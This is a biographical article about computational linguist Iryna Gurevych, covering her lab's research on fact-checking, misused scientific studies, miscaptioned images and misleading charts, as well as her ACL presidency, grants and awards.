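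Language models usually read a text as one long string of words. Gurevych's InterText project was meant to develop models that also use titles, headings, chapters and sections, and that recognise comments, contradictions and implicit references between texts. In April 2022 TU Darmstadt announced that the project had won a five-year Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), which gives these grants to researchers with an outstanding record. The ERC had funded 253 of 1,735 applications, about one in seven. The university reported only a combined sum of five million euros for InterText and a colleague's computer security project. Gurevych's share was 2.5 million, according to *Detect*, a talk announcement from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi.

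PEER, which the DFG lists as Gurevych's current project as applicant, also concerns peer review. The DFG describes it as "a computerized platform for authoring structured peer reviews" and funds it through its line for research data and software. PEER thus continues the lab's practice of building tools for other researchers. A structured review separates different kinds of judgement, which should also make it easier for a program to match a criticism with the passage it concerns.

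### Evidence that does not exist yet

TU Darmstadt named fact-checking as one possible use of InterText, and the lab also researched fact-checking separately. Automatic fact-checkers usually search a trusted source for evidence that contradicts a claim. This works for "Sydney is the capital of Australia", because any encyclopedia gives Canberra as the capital. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022), Glockner, Hou and Gurevych argued that this approach fails for most false claims that do real harm.

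Their main example is the claim that half a million sharks could die for the COVID-19 vaccine. No reliable source had reported that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to write it. Journalists refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. A program given only the wording of the claim can't easily do this. In another example, a report about a Dutch protest against gas extraction refutes a post about a protest against COVID-19 rules only if both describe the same event, but establishing that they do requires already knowing that the post is false.

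To find out how common this is, Glockner and colleagues studied how journalists at PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 100 false claims. They set aside 25 that did not suit text-based systems, such as claims about manipulated images. For 20 of the other 75, the journalists had found evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For 49, they had relied on knowing the claim's source, either to refute the reasoning behind the claim (35) or to show that the source was not credible, for instance because it was satire (14). With only 75 claims, the true share that direct evidence can refute could easily be ten percentage points above or below the measured 27 percent, but it would still be a minority.

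Existing systems nevertheless seemed to do well on real claims, and the researchers suspected that the test data revealed the answers. Ten of the 16 datasets they surveyed contained real misinformation, but none of the ten had evidence that was both sufficient to refute the claims and free of information that appeared only after a fact-check. They then examined MultiFC, a large dataset whose evidence came from Google searches. For 70 percent of its 16,244 false claims, an automatic filter found evidence that seemed to come from a fact-checking article or to repeat its verdict. A manual check confirmed 84 percent of a sample of these finds. The filter also missed leaked evidence for 32 of 100 claims that it had passed as clean.

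A BERT model trained on this data gave the right verdict for 59 percent of PolitiFact claims with leaked evidence, but for only 26 percent of those without. It did almost as well when it received the evidence without the claim, so it had mostly learned to recognise verdicts in the evidence. The gap was smaller for Snopes claims, 69 percent against 57, but most of those had the same verdict anyway. Glockner and colleagues limited their conclusions to claims that professional fact-checkers had selected, mostly from English-speaking countries with good public records. A stronger model would not solve the problem with the data, because a chatbot that searches the web can also find the published fact-check.

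### Real studies behind false claims

Gurevych summed up her later research in a lecture at the Royal Society in London on 17 November 2025, when she received its Milner Award. According to TU Darmstadt's *Iryna Gurevych receives Milner Award and delivers Milner Prize Lecture* (2025), she spoke about misleading content, in which each fact may be correct but the facts are framed to support a false conclusion.

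A blog post about the lecture, *How to Spot and Debunk Misleading Content* (2026), recounts three of her examples. People cited a real laboratory study from 2005 as proof that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. A photograph of a concert crowd in Rio de Janeiro circulated as one of a Trump rally in New Jersey. In a chart that OpenAI showed at the launch of GPT-5, a bar labelled 52 was taller than one labelled 69. She also said that in war zones there may be no universal truth, only competing realities, and that technology can't resolve this.

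In the abstract of an earlier MBZUAI talk, *Towards Real-world Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*, Gurevych said that a good correction must not only call a claim false but also explain why people believed it and why the alternative is correct. In *Missci*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) worked on the first explanation for claims that misuse scientific papers, including the one about hydroxychloroquine.

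They treat such a claim as the conclusion of an argument with one true premise, here that chloroquine, a related drug, reduced infection with a coronavirus. The claim follows only if the reader also accepts two faulty premises. The study used cell cultures, so the reader must assume that what works in cells works in a whole human being (the "fallacy of composition"). It also used SARS-CoV-1, so the reader must assume that the virus behind COVID-19 responds in the same way ("false equivalence"). Exposing these hidden premises refutes the argument even when counter-evidence is missing, as long as the person making the claim has cited a source.

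Three master's students, two in biology and one in linguistics, reconstructed 184 such arguments from articles by HealthFeedback, an organisation that checks health claims with scientists' help. The arguments contained 435 faulty steps, which the students sorted into nine classes of fallacy. For each step, a language model received the claim, the true premise and a relevant fact about the study, such as its use of cell cultures. The model had to write the missing faulty premise and name the fallacy.

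GPT-4 named the right fallacy for 32 percent of the steps in the test set, Llama 2 for 22 percent, and random guessing for 13 percent. GPT-4 got at least one step right in 57 percent of the arguments. When the models received the faulty premise and only had to name the fallacy, GPT-4 reached up to 77 percent and Llama 2 up to 65. The researchers also judged 240 answers by hand. With the better of two prompts, an estimated 87 percent of GPT-4's premises filled the gap in the reasoning, but only about half of its answers also had a matching fallacy name. GPT-4 could therefore often explain an error without classifying it correctly, and the explanation matters more to a reader who wants to know why a claim is false. The students agreed only moderately on the classes, because many faulty steps fit several.

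Glockner and colleagues warned against using such models in practice. Missci contains no accurate claims, so it can't show whether a model would find fallacies in sound reasoning. It also gives the model short paraphrases of the relevant facts, whereas a real system would have to find them in the paper. A follow-up, *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024), linked the arguments to passages from the studies themselves.

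Results that Gurevych presented at a research institute in Amsterdam (*Facts n’ Fiction*, 2025) suggest that giving a model the actual passages can make matters worse. When given no evidence, GPT-4 called 85 percent of the false claims false and none of them true. When given passages from the misused study, it called only 34 percent false and 27 percent true. The share that the small version of Llama 3 called true rose from 0 to 44 percent. This is a serious weakness for systems that give a chatbot documents to make its answers more reliable, but the models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced them.

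### Old photographs with new captions

Photographs can mislead in the same way. In 2023, more than 40 percent of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers examined consisted of images with captions that misrepresented them, according to a survey cited in *COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025). One of Gurevych's examples is a picture shared as showing coronavirus victims in China. It showed an art project in Frankfurt, and Reuters had published it in March 2014.

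Earlier programs mostly gave only a verdict on the caption. COVE first reconstructs the image's original context, which a journalist needs to write a convincing correction and can reuse when the same image reappears with another caption. The program searches the web for copies of the image, looks for matching people and places in Wikipedia, and generates descriptions of what is visible. A language model then fills in seven items: source, date, location, motive, people, things and event. If the date or location is missing, COVE uses the other items to search Wikipedia for it. Finally, a model compares the caption with the reconstructed context.

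On an artificial dataset of mismatched news photos and captions, COVE classified up to 88 percent of the captions correctly, compared with 94 percent for the best existing system. On 624 real images, each with one true and one false caption, that system's accuracy fell to 53 percent, where guessing would get 50. COVE reached 58 percent, an improvement still far too small for practical use.

The main difficulty was finding the context. Given the correct context, the same language model judged 96 percent of the captions correctly. That figure is somewhat inflated, because GPT-4 had written the true captions from the same context records. Most of the real images came from East Africa and South Asia, where the models had less information to use, and the web pages about them were often in languages such as Amharic or Hindi. Geng, Tonglet and Gurevych's *M4FC* (2025) is a dataset for similar questions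 in several languages, and *NewsRECON* (2026) searches news articles for the missing context.

### Charts that distort true numbers

A chart can mislead even when all its numbers are correct. If the vertical axis starts at 50 instead of 0, a small difference looks large. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) tested 19 image-reading models on 143 questions about charts with such flaws. The models answered 26.4 percent correctly on average, almost the same as guessing (25.6 percent). According to the blog post about the Milner lecture, they scored below chance, but this was true only of some models, not of the average. On 124 questions about charts without such flaws, the models got about half right.

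Such charts also mislead people, but less often. On one of the test sets, human accuracy dropped from 80 percent on non-misleading charts to 39 percent on misleading ones, while the models' accuracy dropped from 52 to 24 percent. People and models also make different mistakes. On charts that show amounts as areas, people were right 92 percent of the time and the models 7 percent. The models did better than people on charts with two different vertical axes, at 36 percent against 16. A warning system designed for human readers may therefore not protect a model.

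The researchers tried six remedies on three mid-sized models:

| Remedy | Effect on misleading charts | Effect on honest charts |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the numbers into a table and answer from the table alone | 15 to 20 points better | Up to 8.5 points worse |
| Extract the numbers and redraw the chart with standard settings | Smaller gains, significant for two of the three models | No significant loss |
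| Warn the model about the specific flaw | At most 5 points better, not significant | No reliable benefit |
| Add the axis labels, the table or both to the original chart | No significant gain | No reliable benefit |

The table did not help the models while they could still see the misleading chart, because they relied on the image. The successful remedies removed the chart, but they depend on extracting its numbers correctly, which is hard for maps and crowded scatter plots. The redrawing method does not support maps at all. The test sets are also small, and all 19 models came out in 2023 or 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

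A program that could detect misleading charts could leave the others alone. For this purpose, *Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,604 real charts, about 70 percent of which have at least one of 12 flaws, and 57,665 artificial charts generated for training. General models that read images did best on the real charts. Programs trained on the artificial charts, or using fixed rules about axes, did better on artificial ones but often failed to read the axes of real charts. Tonglet and colleagues concluded that the task remains very difficult.

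Other researchers have been more optimistic. Lo and Qu (2024), in *How Good (Or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?*, tested four models on up to 21 kinds of flaw and found a "strong capability" for understanding charts and thinking critically about them. They used only 150 charts, and accuracy fell as they asked about more flaws at once. Das and Mueller later used a better prompt and reported high accuracy on part of the same collection of misleading charts.

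Part of the disagreement comes from how much help the models receive. *True (VIS) Lies* (2026) notes that a model has an easier task when it knows which flaws to look for than when it must notice them unprompted, as when a user simply asks what a chart means. Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues define all 12 flaws in the prompt they use to test models on their collection, so their results may overstate how well the models would detect flaws in everyday use.

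## Offices, chairs, honours and public statements since 2020

In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main international scientific society for NLP, chose Gurevych as one of nine new fellows. The ACL (2020) cited her "theoretical and practical contributions to deep learning models for NLP", her work on computational argumentation, and her services to the society and to NLP in Germany. According to the ACL, a nominator must make a detailed case for a candidate and two other people must recommend them before a committee decides. People in her own field therefore judged her for the fellowship, unlike for most of her later honours.

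### President of the ACL

In November 2020 Gurevych was also elected vice-president-elect of the ACL, an office that leads to the presidency. She held it in 2021, then served as vice-president in 2022 and president in 2023 before becoming past president. Her duties included leading decisions about conferences and managing debates among members, according to TU Darmstadt's *Prof. Dr. Iryna Gurevych elected as future president (2023) of the Association* (2020). Conferences matter more in NLP than in most sciences because researchers publish many of their main results there instead of in journals.

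The announcement described her aims as "diversity across multiple dimensions". She wanted to combine knowledge from AI, linguistics and their subfields, and to promote new datasets and problem definitions alongside theoretical and technical work. She wanted to support underrepresented countries and members, and to develop conferences that people could attend on site or online.

The biggest decisions of her term were about peer review. For its 2024 conferences, the society required authors to submit all papers through ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared reviewing service. Previously, authors could send a paper directly to one conference, which organised the reviews and decided whether to accept it. ARR separates these steps, as ACL Rolling Review's *A centralized reviewing service for ACL conferences* explains. Authors submit a paper to the service, receive reviews, and can then revise and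 resubmit it in a later cycle without starting over. When they are satisfied, they "commit" the paper and its reviews to a conference, which only decides whether to accept it.

This was a joint decision by the chairs of the 2024 conferences, with feedback from ARR and the ACL's executive committee, and the ACL announced it at its 2023 business meeting. Gurevych was responsible for reporting to the executive committee on plans for the 2024 conference. Her report in ACL's *2023Q3 Reports* (2023) noted that talks with ARR had continued and that the society had approved a budget for technical development.

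The other change concerned preprints, the versions of papers that researchers put online before a conference accepts them. ACL reviewers are not supposed to know whose paper they are judging, so from 2018 the society barred authors from posting a paper under their own names during an "anonymity period", from a month before the deadline until the decision. The rule was meant to stop reviewers from favouring well-known people and institutions. Critics objected that the field moved too fast for such a delay, and that the delay hurt early-career researchers most, since established ones were under less pressure to publish quickly.

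ACL's *2023Q3 Agenda* (2023) lists a discussion of the anonymity period under the names of Gurevych and a colleague. A working group examined the rule, and in its *Survey on Anonymity Period Policy* the ACL asked members about letting authors post preprints at any time and mention them at any time, including on social media. The executive committee voted to drop the anonymity period. The ACL adopted the working group's recommendations on 12 January 2024, just after Gurevych's year as president. Authors must still remove their names from the version they submit, and the ACL asks them not to publicise a paper too heavily, because it needs qualified reviewers who don't know who wrote the paper.

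Neither reform was among the aims announced in 2020, although the second may help some of the younger members she had promised to support. The executive's discussions about where and how to hold conferences were closer to those aims. ACL's *2023Q3 Minutes* (2023) record that the executive considered a plan to spread conferences more evenly around the world, and cheaper registration for people attending online. Two other members were to work on a joint call for conference bids. Gurevych and Emily Bender, the next president, were to draft a rule that at least one author of each accepted paper must register by the early deadline. These tasks had yet to be done, so they are weak evidence of any change in who took part. One attendee's slides, Charles University's *ACL 2023 for Hejnice 2023* (2023), record from the presidential address that China submitted the most papers that year, followed by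 the United States.

The same attendee estimated that about half the papers at the 2023 conference involved prompting large language models. ChatGPT had come out only the previous November. At the business meeting, Gurevych organised a panel on what was left for NLP to do. Its topics included invented facts, bias, the job market, artificial general intelligence, and the competition between open science and commercial models.

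She remained active in the society after her presidency. ACL's *2024Q1 Minutes (public version)* (2024) record a proposal for a permanent committee on peer review. Other members worried that this committee would overlap with a new one on publication ethics, so she was to revise the proposal. The executive also wanted rules against reviewers using a language model to write reviews of papers they had not read, but did not want to discourage useful automation, such as programs that find related work.

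Gurevych has also been president of SIGDAT, the ACL's special interest group for data-driven methods, which runs EMNLP, another of the field's leading conferences. Her Academia Europaea biography gives no dates for this presidency, but it had ended by December 2025 if the biography's phrase "has served" applies to both presidencies.

### Money to stay in Hesse

In 2021, while Gurevych was rising through the ACL's offices, Hesse awarded her the first LOEWE top professorship ("LOEWE-Spitzen-Professur") to keep her in the state. LOEWE, the state's research funding programme, had just created these chairs to bring internationally known researchers to Hesse or stop them from leaving. An established researcher can receive between 1.5 and 3 million euros over five years for staff and equipment, according to TU Darmstadt's magazine *hoch3* (2021).

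Gurevych's award was about 2.52 million euros, nearly twice her Lichtenberg grant. According to emergenCITY, it was meant to keep her at TU Darmstadt and in the state. The university's president, Tanja Brühl, welcomed her staying. Neither named another university that had tried to recruit her. She already held a permanent chair, so the award paid for research rather than a new professorship. According to the magazine, her team wanted to study how a program can learn from few examples, cope with unfamiliar subjects, and learn from users' data while protecting their privacy.

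The state's science minister, Angela Dorn, said the money would let Gurevych continue to lead a project on how AI could analyse data to improve political decisions. The project's partners were the universities of Darmstadt, Frankfurt and Mainz and a peace research institute in Frankfurt.

"First" here means the first in a series of appointments. According to her CV at Academia Europaea, three to five of these chairs are awarded each year across all subjects. A five-year term that began in 2021 would end in 2026, and it is unclear whether Hesse has extended or replaced hers.

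Dorn especially praised Gurevych's role as a founding member of hessian.AI, the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence. Thirteen Hessian universities founded the research centre in 2020 with funding from the state government. It connects AI researchers who remain employed at their own universities. The centre has called Gurevych its "co-founder", but "founding member" is more precise, since she was one of a group of professors and did not direct it. Kristian Kersting, a colleague at TU Darmstadt, was its founding co-director.

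### Posts beyond the university

Gurevych has added several part-time roles to her chair in Darmstadt. She has been an adjunct professor at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi since 2022, and an affiliated professor at INSAIT, a computer science institute in Sofia, since 2024. She also belongs to the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of AI researchers, and has co-directed its NLP programme since 2020. The university's magazine dates her ELLIS fellowship to 2019, while her Academia Europaea biography gives 2020.

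Gurevych's post at ATHENE, Germany's national research centre for applied cybersecurity, is the one closest to her current research. The Fraunhofer Society runs ATHENE with TU Darmstadt and two other universities, and the federal government and Hesse fund it. She was already one of its leading scientists in 2021. On 14 July 2025, ATHENE gave her its first Distinguished Professorship, which comes with long-term funding for a research project.

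Gurevych's cybersecurity project is partly about protecting people rather than computers. An attacker who can't break into a company's network may instead send an email that persuades an employee to hand over a password. Disinformation influences a larger public in a similar way. ATHENE's *Cybersecurity and artificial intelligence* (2025) uses the term "cognitive security" for defending people's perception and decisions against such influence. The project studies how to automatically detect disinformation that combines text with images or other media, how people can work safely with AI, and how to explain and control what large language models do.

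ATHENE says her research has contributed "significantly" to the early detection of manipulation and disinformation. That is generous, at least for the image research, because COVE, her lab's caption checker, did little better than guessing on real images. The amount of work remaining is a better justification for the long-term funding.

In her newest affiliation, Gurevych is one of the first Fellows of the Max Planck School of Biomedical Artificial Intelligence, according to hessian.AI's announcement, *Iryna Gurevych becomes a Fellow of the new Max Planck School*. The Max Planck Society started this graduate school for doctoral students who develop AI methods for basic research in the life sciences, and it involves researchers from eleven German states. Her lab has worked on biomedical texts, such as the studies behind false health claims, but biology itself has not been one of its main subjects.

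### Three academies and the Milner Award

Gurevych joined the technological sciences class of the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities in 2022. In February 2024 she became a member of the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy. TU Darmstadt's *Professor Gurevych is a new member of the Leopoldina* (2024) describes membership as one of the highest scientific honours in the country. Academia Europaea elected her to its informatics section in 2025.

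In August 2024 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, announced that Gurevych would receive its Milner Award for 2025. The award is for outstanding computer scientists who are likely to achieve more and who are European or have lived in Europe for at least a year. Microsoft Research supports the award, but its employees can't win it. The society's Council chooses the winner on the advice of a committee from the British, French and German national academies. The winner receives a bronze medal and 5,000 pounds and gives a public lecture. Gurevych spoke about misleading content in hers.

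The Royal Society's *Milner Award and Lecture* cites Gurevych for contributions to NLP and AI that combine a "deep understanding of human language and cognitive faculty" with current machine learning, which fits her start as a linguist. The citation names no particular result, but the university's announcement mentions her early use of Wikipedia, neural text representations, and methods for adapting large models by training few weights. In TU Darmstadt's *Iryna Gurevych awarded the 2025 Milner Award by the Royal Society!* (2024), Gurevych called the prize a recognition of her whole team's work and said she expected it to help her recruit young researchers.

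The announcements also made several claims about who was "first", and not all of them are right. TU Darmstadt called her the first female scientist "from Germany" and the first German university professor to win. In *TU computer scientist Iryna Gurevych receives prestigious “Milner Award”*, hessian.AI called her the first female scientist "in Germany" and the first female university professor. The Royal Society's list of past winners helps to sort these out:

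| Claim | Is it right? | Earlier winners who matter |
|---|---|---|
| First woman working in Germany | Yes | The earlier women worked in Britain and France |
| First woman from Germany | Not if "from" means origin | Cordelia Schmid (2020) is German but works in France |
| First female university professor | No | Marta Kwiatkowska (2018) of Oxford and Yvonne Rogers (2022) of University College London |
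| First professor at a German university | Yes, if it means the winner's main post | Bernhard Schölkopf (2014) and Eugene Myers (2019) worked mainly at Max Planck institutes |

Gurevych came to Germany from Ukraine, so TU Darmstadt was presumably referring to where she works. Accounts give different years for the award because the society announced it in 2024 but counts her as the 2025 winner.

### From "more risk" to "AI first"

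Gurevych has often spoken publicly about language models since ChatGPT appeared. Much of the accessible record is headlines and short summaries from her lab, which are less reliable evidence of her views than direct quotations.

In July 2023 the university's magazine interviewed Gurevych under the headline "Currently more risk than real benefit". The headline was in quotation marks, so the words are probably hers, perhaps shortened. The lab's notice of the interview, TU Darmstadt's *We should encourage the most careful and responsible use of data* (2023), uses another quotation as its title.

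In May 2025 the *DAAD Journal*, published by the German Academic Exchange Service, ran an interview with Gurevych under a title that means "Large language models are becoming our everyday companions". According to the lab's summary of the same title (TU Darmstadt, 2025), she discussed the models' effects on education and ethics and explained why people need to think critically when using them.

In the ATHENE announcement two months later, Gurevych called secure and trustworthy AI "one of the greatest challenges in modern computer science" and said language models were fundamentally changing education, work and medicine. She said her team wanted AI to become "a trustworthy ally and a welcome member of society". The last phrase is striking because her project is about controlling these systems, and people don't usually speak of controlling members of a society. She did not suggest, however,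 that present models had reached this goal.

She also wrote for general readers with Irina Bigoulaeva, a researcher in her lab. Their guest article for the university's magazine in May 2025 described their research on generative AI and examined models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That November they published an article on AI's progress in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a national newspaper. According to the lab's summary, TU Darmstadt's *How Far Artificial Intelligence Has Really Come* (2025), they covered the fast pace of new releases, programs that use tools and act as agents, and the limits of test scores. Her lab had encountered those limits in its own work on search and fact-checking.

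In the abstract of her conference talk *Please meet AI, our dear new colleague*, Gurevych (2025) asked whether technology could make scientists obsolete and argued that AI can effectively support specific steps of their work. These steps included writing and revising manuscripts, assessing their quality, and peer review, much of which her lab already studied in InterText.

In September 2026 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* interviewed her for an article by Nils Althaus about AI that writes papers, reviews them and increasingly does the research itself. According to the lab's summary in TU Darmstadt's *Press coverage*, she argued that science will be "AI first", and that people will then keep responsibility for research only if they can verify what AI systems produce and control what those systems do.
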